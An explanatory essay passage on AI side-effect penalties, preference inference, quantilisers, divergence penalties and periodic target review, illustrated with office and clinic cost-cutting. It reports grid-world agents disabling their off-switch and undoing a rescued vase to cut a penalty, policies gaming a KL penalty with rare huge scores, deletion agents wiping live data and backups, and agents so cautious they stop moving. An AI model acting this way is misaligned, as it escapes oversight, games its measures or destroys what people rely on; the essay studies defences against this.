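max(*R*(baseline, *x*) − *R*(present, *x*), 0)

Suppose a room contains two vases, each of which is whole or broken, so there are four possible states. With both vases whole, the robot can reach all four. If it breaks one vase, it can reach only two, and the penalty is 0.5. If it breaks both, it can reach only one, and the penalty is 0.75. A simpler rule, based only on whether the robot could restore the original state, gives the maximum penalty for the first broken vase, so the robot has no incentive to avoid breaking the second.

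*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) extends the idea from reaching states to achieving goals. The designer gives the system *n* extra goals, called auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. The version in Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, is

*R*_AUP(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − (*λ*/*n*) Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

*R* is the ordinary reward for taking action *a* in state *s*. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is how much of goal *i* the system could still achieve after that action, and ∅ means doing nothing. An action therefore receives a large penalty if it greatly changes what the system could do afterwards, compared with doing nothing.

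For example, an agent freeing disk space might have four auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if it does nothing. Deleting a file earns a reward of 1 but makes one goal impossible, reducing its value from 10 to 0. The average change across the four goals is 10/4, or 2.5, so with *λ* = 0.5 the penalty is 1.25. The total is 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, and the agent leaves the file alone. Compressing the file earns only 0.8 but reduces one goal from 10 to 9, for a total of 0.8 − 0.125 = 0.675, so the agent compresses it.

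*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) compared penalties in five tiny grid worlds. In one, the shortest route to the goal pushed a crate into a corner from which it could not be retrieved. The other four tested whether the agent would bump into a person, disable its own off-switch, put a vase it had rescued back on the conveyor belt, or stop a pallet on its way to someone.

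| Agent | Spares the crate | Avoids the person | Leaves the off-switch alone | Leaves the vase safe | Lets the pallet pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, compared with skipping the latest action | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

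Most of these failures came from the choice of baseline. An agent penalised for differences from the starting state has a reason to stop other people's changes, such as delivering the pallet. If the baseline is instead the world as it would be had the agent never acted, a rescued vase counts as a deviation, because it would have broken. The agent collects its reward for the rescue and then puts the vase back on the belt to reduce the penalty.

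The off-switch result explains why AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that avoids being switched off can do more than one that allows it, so penalising only losses would not deter it from interfering with the switch. The full AUP agent needed an accurate model of its world to predict this gain several steps ahead, and a version that learned without one failed the test.

SafeLife is a much larger test, a game with billions of possible states. The agent earns a reward for creating or removing certain cells, but the reward does not count damage to fragile green patterns nearby. On some tasks, the AUP agent disturbed these patterns far less than an ordinary agent did, using a single auxiliary goal that nobody had designed for the task. In the task with the most unpredictable surroundings, it earned 111 per cent of the ordinary agent's reward with 39 per cent of the side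 effects. In a task with more green cells to avoid, it caused 63 per cent of the side effects but earned less reward.

Only one of the four tasks rewarded removal, and on that task AUP reduced side effects by only about a quarter. The researchers had tuned the method on a building task, so poor tuning may explain some of this. But removing waste is also especially difficult under any penalty on change, because the change is what the person asked for. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. The penalty has to be weak enough to let the agent break the eggs and strong enough to stop it from breaking a vase. That works if the omelette earns a large reward and walking through the vase saves only a few seconds.

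In a savings drive, however, scrapping a useless server and scrapping a useful spare may earn the same reward and rule out the same number of arbitrary future uses. If so, a penalty strong enough to protect the spare also protects the useless server. In SafeLife, the agent became more cautious as the penalty increased, and eventually stopped moving.

Better auxiliary goals might help. The 2019 paper suggests giving an agent goals from related tasks, such as handling vases or using the factory's equipment. Running a normal clinic next Monday could be one such goal for the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Cancelling the internet service or the maintenance of ceiling lifts would make that much harder, while cancelling a consultant's slides would hardly affect it. A single goal like this can protect many services that nobody listed, but only if the system has accurate information about what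 a clinic depends on, and the VA's model had only the first few pages of each contract.

Researchers have started to apply the idea to language models. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) presents a method adapted from AUP. In a text-based game, the method reduced ethical violations from 21.5 to 12.7 per cent without reducing the agent's reward.

### Clues in the present state of things

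Penalties for change treat every loss as bad, but the world contains evidence about which losses people would mind. Shah and colleagues observe that people have usually arranged a place to suit themselves before a robot arrives. In their main example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. The vase is still whole although Alice has been walking around the room, so the robot infers that she has been avoiding it.

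Their algorithm considers many possible reward functions for Alice. For each, it calculates the probability that someone with those preferences would have left the room as the robot finds it, summed over all the routes she could have taken. It then chooses the most probable reward function, based on this calculation and on how plausible each function seemed beforehand, and adds it to the reward for the task.

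The more times Alice has crossed the room, the stronger the evidence an intact vase gives that she avoids it. Suppose that someone who didn't care about the vase would have a 50% chance of breaking it on each trip. After one trip, the vase is twice as likely to be intact if Alice avoids it as if she doesn't care. After ten trips, it is 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as likely.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes a similar case in which a robot could cross a carpet. If the carpet is pristine, people have probably been walking round it on purpose, and the robot should go round it too.

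The method can also identify changes that people want. In another test, a toy train needed fresh batteries to keep running, but the robot's instructions mentioned only reaching a door. One of two batteries was already gone and the train was still running, so the algorithm inferred that Alice was willing to use up batteries to keep it going. The robot delivered the second one. Robots with a penalty for side effects left the battery alone, and the train stopped. An office could likewise learn that people mean some of its stocks to be used.

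These were small demonstrations in which the researchers told the algorithm how the world worked and which features might matter. The method failed when the vase was far from any route Alice would have taken. She had never had a chance to break it, so its survival was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot walked through it. When the algorithm didn't know where Alice had started, it considered routes that would have taken her past the vase, and the robot avoided breaking it.

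If managers have examined a spare server in ten annual reviews and kept it each time, somebody probably had a reason. But when a subscription has renewed itself for ten years without anyone reading the invoice, its survival is evidence of neglect. Before treating something's survival as a sign that it is useful, an investigator should therefore ask who last had the chance to remove it, and whether they knew they could.

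The present state may also reflect the wishes of only some people, or obstacles that nobody chose. American hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. A system that inferred the hospitals' values from this pattern would preserve the disparity.

Shah and colleagues point out that the inferred reward usually favours keeping things as they are, while the task usually requires a change. They added the inferred reward to the task reward with adjustable weights, but suggest that a robot could instead tell Alice about the conflict and ask what she wants.

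### The instruction as evidence

A system can also treat an instruction as evidence of what a person wants, given the circumstances in which they gave it, instead of as a complete statement of what they want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) developed this idea for reward functions. In its example, a designer expects a robot to encounter only grass and dirt, so she writes a reward for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then encounters lava, which her reward doesn't cover.

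Their method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that work well in the situations they have in mind. Formally,

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(*β* × *V*)

where *V* is the true reward that a robot following the written one would earn in the designer's test environment, and *β* is how good the designer is at this. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward.

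The test environment contained no lava, so the designer would have written the same reward whether the true reward heavily penalised lava or ignored it. Her choice is therefore no evidence about lava, and the robot should stay as uncertain about lava as it was before reading her reward.

The robot then has to act on its uncertainty about the reward. Suppose that crossing a square of lava is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10. The average is zero, so a robot that maximises the average takes any short cut across the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot instead judges each route by the worst of the plausible rewards, so it goes around the lava.

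In the simulations, the designer's map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the robot's map was 5 per cent lava. The cautious robot avoided lava much more often than one that took the reward literally. This still worked when neither the designer nor the robot had a category for lava and each square was represented only by a list of 50 numbers. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into one of the known types. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target. It was also harder for the cautious robot to work out its uncertainty from terrain that the classifier had already sorted.

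This caution also makes the robot avoid good things it has not seen before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, which the robot would avoid for the same reason it avoids lava. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key to using this kind of uncertainty well.

An order to cut waste depends on its context in the same way. If a director says "cut everything that does not serve customers" while looking at a pile of unread magazines, the order is good evidence that the director wants the magazines cut, but almost no evidence about the servers. The staff could cancel the magazines and ask about the server. Each question would take a few minutes of the director's time, so the staff should save their questions for items unlike the ones the director had in mind.

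OpenAI has adopted a related principle in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its language models to behave, which it updated in October 2026. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models should serve what people value, within limits that OpenAI sets and under human oversight, and instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. An agent following this principle would have grounds to question an order that seemed to require cutting off a hospital's internet.

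The Model Spec relies on the model's judgement instead of a calculation over possible rewards. It describes what OpenAI intends, not how often models comply. More room for interpretation also allows more mistakes of another kind. For example, an assistant might keep finding deeper reasons to leave the library open when the director really wants to close it.

### Less optimisation

The clinic did best when its manager stopped about two-thirds of the way to the highest possible score. Karwowski and colleagues' rule for stopping early prevents overoptimisation but gives up some reward, and it needs an upper limit on how far the proxy's direction differs from the true one. The loss tended to be smaller when the two directions were close.

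If experts can judge the true objective but are expensive to consult, designers can use a limited number of their judgements to estimate how much the proxy differs from it. Karwowski and colleagues also suggest collecting more information about the true objective when optimisation reaches the stopping point. Optimisation could then continue with a better proxy.

A *quantiliser*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, also limits optimisation. It takes the options people would ordinarily choose, ranks them by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, instead of taking the highest-ranked one.

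This puts a limit on the expected harm. If an option has an ordinary probability of *p*, a quantiliser chooses it with a probability of at most *p*/*q*. Multiplying each option's harm by its probability and adding up gives

expected harm ≤ (1/*q*) × ordinary expected harm

provided that harm is never negative. Suppose one in 1,000 of the savings plans that managers ordinarily propose would cause £1 million of damage, and the rest would cause none. Choosing a plan at random has an expected harm of £1,000. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 has an expected harm of at most £10,000, even if the damaging plan looks like the best one on paper. A system that always takes the top plan would choose it every time, at a cost of £1 million.

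The protection disappears as *q* gets smaller. With *q* = 0.001, the limit in this example is £1 million. The protection also weakens when a system makes many choices in a row, because the probability of a whole sequence can grow by a factor of 1/*q* at each step, or ten billion over ten steps with *q* = 0.1. A quantiliser should therefore choose between complete plans where possible. Because it draws on ordinary behaviour, it also repeats that behaviour's faults, so it offers little protection in an organisation where managers routinely cut maintenance. Krakovna and colleagues add that the method provides no way to measure side effects.

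*Correlated Proxies*, by Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan, also starts from ordinary behaviour. Its method penalises a new policy for moving away from the base policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. AI developers often use the KL divergence for such penalties, but a policy can get round a KL penalty by producing enormous scores very rarely. The paper recommends the *chi-squared divergence* instead:

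χ²(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ (*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*))² / *Q*(*x*)

where *P* is the new policy and *Q* the base policy. In an earlier example, a policy scored above a million once in 100,000 responses, when the original would have done so once in 10¹⁸. Its KL divergence was only about 0.0003. Its chi-squared divergence is about (10⁻⁵)²/10⁻¹⁸, or 100 million, so a penalty based on it would rule the policy out.

A short calculation shows how this protects the true reward. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy, and let *r* be their correlation there. The proxy then equals *r* times the true reward plus an error with a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²). Moving to a new policy can change the average of that error by at most √χ² of its standard deviations, so

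true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²)χ²)) / *r*

With a correlation of 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, error can add at most 0.6 to the proxy's gain. If the proxy rises by 0.9, the true reward must therefore rise by at least 0.375. If the proxy rises by only 0.5, the formula doesn't guarantee any rise in the true reward. A higher correlation lets the policy move further with the same guarantee.

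Laidlaw and colleagues compare the situations that two policies lead to as well as the actions they take, because one unusual action at the wrong moment can lead somewhere the base policy never goes. They tested the method in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood sugar control, and on a language model. Penalties based on situations achieved higher true reward in every setting than the usual penalties based on actions, and chi-squared penalties often did better than KL penalties.

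The penalty for departing from the base policy keeps the system close to current practice. If that practice is wasteful in a way that only a radical change would fix, the penalty discourages that change too.

### Changing the target during the work

A target that is right this year can be wrong next year because the work has changed what is scarce. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove theorems that explain why an optimiser drives omitted goods to their minimum. They also examine what happens if the optimiser leaves those goods alone or if a person keeps changing the target. These results assume smooth functions, a true value with steady or decreasing returns, and resource requirements that rise at a steady or increasing rate.

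Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show in their Proposition 2 that overoptimisation cannot occur if the optimiser holds every omitted good at its present level and the proxy values the remaining goods correctly. Every gain on the proxy is then an equal gain in true value. The badly run clinic with spare capacity could raise its true value from 12 to 18.8 this way. But the clinic that started at full capacity would gain nothing, because it could add consultations only by cutting something else. The guarantee requires the optimiser to leave even unnamed goods unchanged, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell regard as a hard problem. They cite penalties for side effects as early attempts to solve it.

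The alternative is to allow cuts and review the target regularly. In the worst case, an optimiser might destroy a huge amount of an omitted good for a tiny gain on the proxy, so the only way to guarantee no loss is to switch it off at once, which also guarantees no gain (Proposition 3). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the optimiser is *efficient*, meaning that it never cuts an omitted good further than its gain on the proxy requires.

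Under that assumption, Theorem 3 shows how to choose a proxy that is safe to optimise for a while. The person includes the goods with the highest sensitivity, meaning those that currently add the most value for each extra unit of resources. Any efficient change that raises this proxy also raises true value, as long as it stays close enough to the starting point.

Proposition 4 limits how fast the world can change. If the state of the world changes at a rate below *ε* and the person reviews the target every *δ* units of time, the state moves less than *εδ* between reviews. True value keeps rising as long as every state within that distance of the state at the last review is in the safe region.

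The clinic that started at (1, 1, 7, 7) shows why the speed matters. Consultations and vaccinations are the right services to measure there because they have the highest sensitivity. If the manager raises each by one level a month, all four services are at level 5 after four months, and their sensitivities are equal. An authority that reviews the target every month stops there, with a true value of 20. If reviews were annual, the manager would have closed both unmeasured services months before the first one. An AI system that finished the work in an afternoon would need reviews every few minutes.

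Combining repeated reviews with fixed omitted goods leads to the best possible state. Under Proposition 5, the person includes only the most and the least sensitive goods at each review, and the optimiser holds everything else constant. In the clinic, the authority could first ask the manager to trade home visits for consultations while keeping the other two services unchanged. The best balance is level 5 for both, which raises true value from 16 to 18. Doing the same with carers' support and vaccinations then raises it to 20.

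For this to work, the person must know at every review which goods now matter most and least, though nobody has to write down the full objective. The German foresters could not have done so, because the damage to the wood took generations to appear. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also note that the system must not hinder the person from changing the target. They acknowledge that Proposition 5 needs the assumptions of both approaches, each of which is hard to satisfy in practice.

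### Reversible cuts, permissions and review

Correcting an objective doesn't help with irreversible damage. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli give the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because of a mistake in its reward. The designers can fix the reward immediately, but the equipment stays broken.

Reversible deletion is the cheapest protection for anything digital. An agent moves files to an archive, and a separate process erases them after, say, 90 days. If the agent removes a terabyte a month, the organisation pays to store about three terabytes that it may not need. As with any trial removal, the waiting period has to be longer than the gap between uses. The agent must also be unable to empty the archive. Alexey Grigorev and PocketOS both had backups, but in each case the operation that deleted the live data also deleted the backups.

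Narrow permissions limit how much one mistake can destroy. For example, an agent can be allowed to delete files it created but have to ask before deleting anything else. This would have stopped the PocketOS agent. However, approval requests interrupt people, who may start approving them without reading if they get hundreds of harmless ones a day. It therefore makes sense to require approval only for actions that are hard to reverse.

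Staged cuts let an organisation learn from a small number of mistakes. In the earlier example, a tool flagged 140 contracts as useless, but 95 of them were useful. If the organisation first cancels ten at random, it will cancel about seven useful ones. People will probably notice some of the losses, and the organisation can then stop before cancelling the other 130.

Suppose each contract costs £10,000 a year and the pause lasts three months. About 42 of the remaining 130 contracts are useless, so paying for them during the pause wastes roughly £105,000. Managers should weigh that against the harm from cancelling the other 88 or so, which are useful. A three-month pause will not reveal harm that takes years to appear, such as the loss of medical research.

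People who know the work can sometimes provide information that no trial would reveal. A nurse could have quickly told the VA's reviewers what a ceiling lift is for. But reviewers need the authority to stop a cut, and more time than some VA staff had. Staff who benefit from a contract will also tend to defend it, so a manager should ask them what would stop working without it and then check the answer.

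Expert review can fail even when reviewers have enough time, as it mostly did with the cost-based algorithm for choosing patients. Reviewers who see only a tool's shortlist cannot notice whom it left out.

### The director's order, with safeguards

The director of the small office told the staff to cut everything that does not serve customers. Suppose they find £12,000 a year of possible savings:

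| Item | Yearly saving |
|---|---|
| Magazine subscriptions and duplicate forms | £1,500 |
| Unused software licences | £2,500 |
| Spare server | £2,000 |
| Boiler inspection | £1,000 |
| One day a week of the clerk who remembers the old filing system | £5,000 |

A director could set floors that require the office to reopen within a day if the main server fails and to keep its boiler inspected. These floors protect only what the director thought of, and few directors would think to set one for a single clerk's memory.

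A penalty for side effects would weigh more heavily on losing the clerk than on cancelling a magazine subscription, since the office can renew the subscription next month but may never recover what she knows. It would also penalise throwing out a cupboard of obsolete forms that nobody could replace, so someone still has to decide whether the forms matter.

Each item's history gives further clues. If the previous director bought the spare server after a breakdown and kept it through several budget reviews, somebody evidently valued it. The subscriptions renew automatically, so the fact that they are still active is little evidence that anyone values them.

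The staff should also remember what prompted the order. If the director had just found a stack of unopened magazines, the order clearly covers those. It is much less clear that it covers the clerk, so the staff should ask before reducing her hours.

The director can reduce the pressure by asking for £4,000 of savings instead of as much as possible. Cutting the subscriptions, duplicate forms and licences would meet that target, and offices ordinarily cut such things. A target of £10,000 would require cutting the clerk's day and at least one of the other two risky items.

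After three months, the director reviews the target. If customers now wait longer because the remaining clerks cannot find old files, knowledge of the filing system has become the most urgent thing to protect, and the next target should include it.

The staff suspend the licences for a year before giving them up, in case someone needs one for the annual accounts. They may cancel subscriptions themselves but need the director's approval to dispose of equipment. The clerk uses the working day that may be cut to write down how the filing system works, and a colleague then tries to manage without her for a few months.

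In the first year the office saves at most £4,000 instead of £12,000, and the questions and reviews might take £500 of staff time. If the colleague manages well, the yearly saving can later rise to £9,000. The office keeps the spare server and the boiler inspection, which cost the remaining £3,000.
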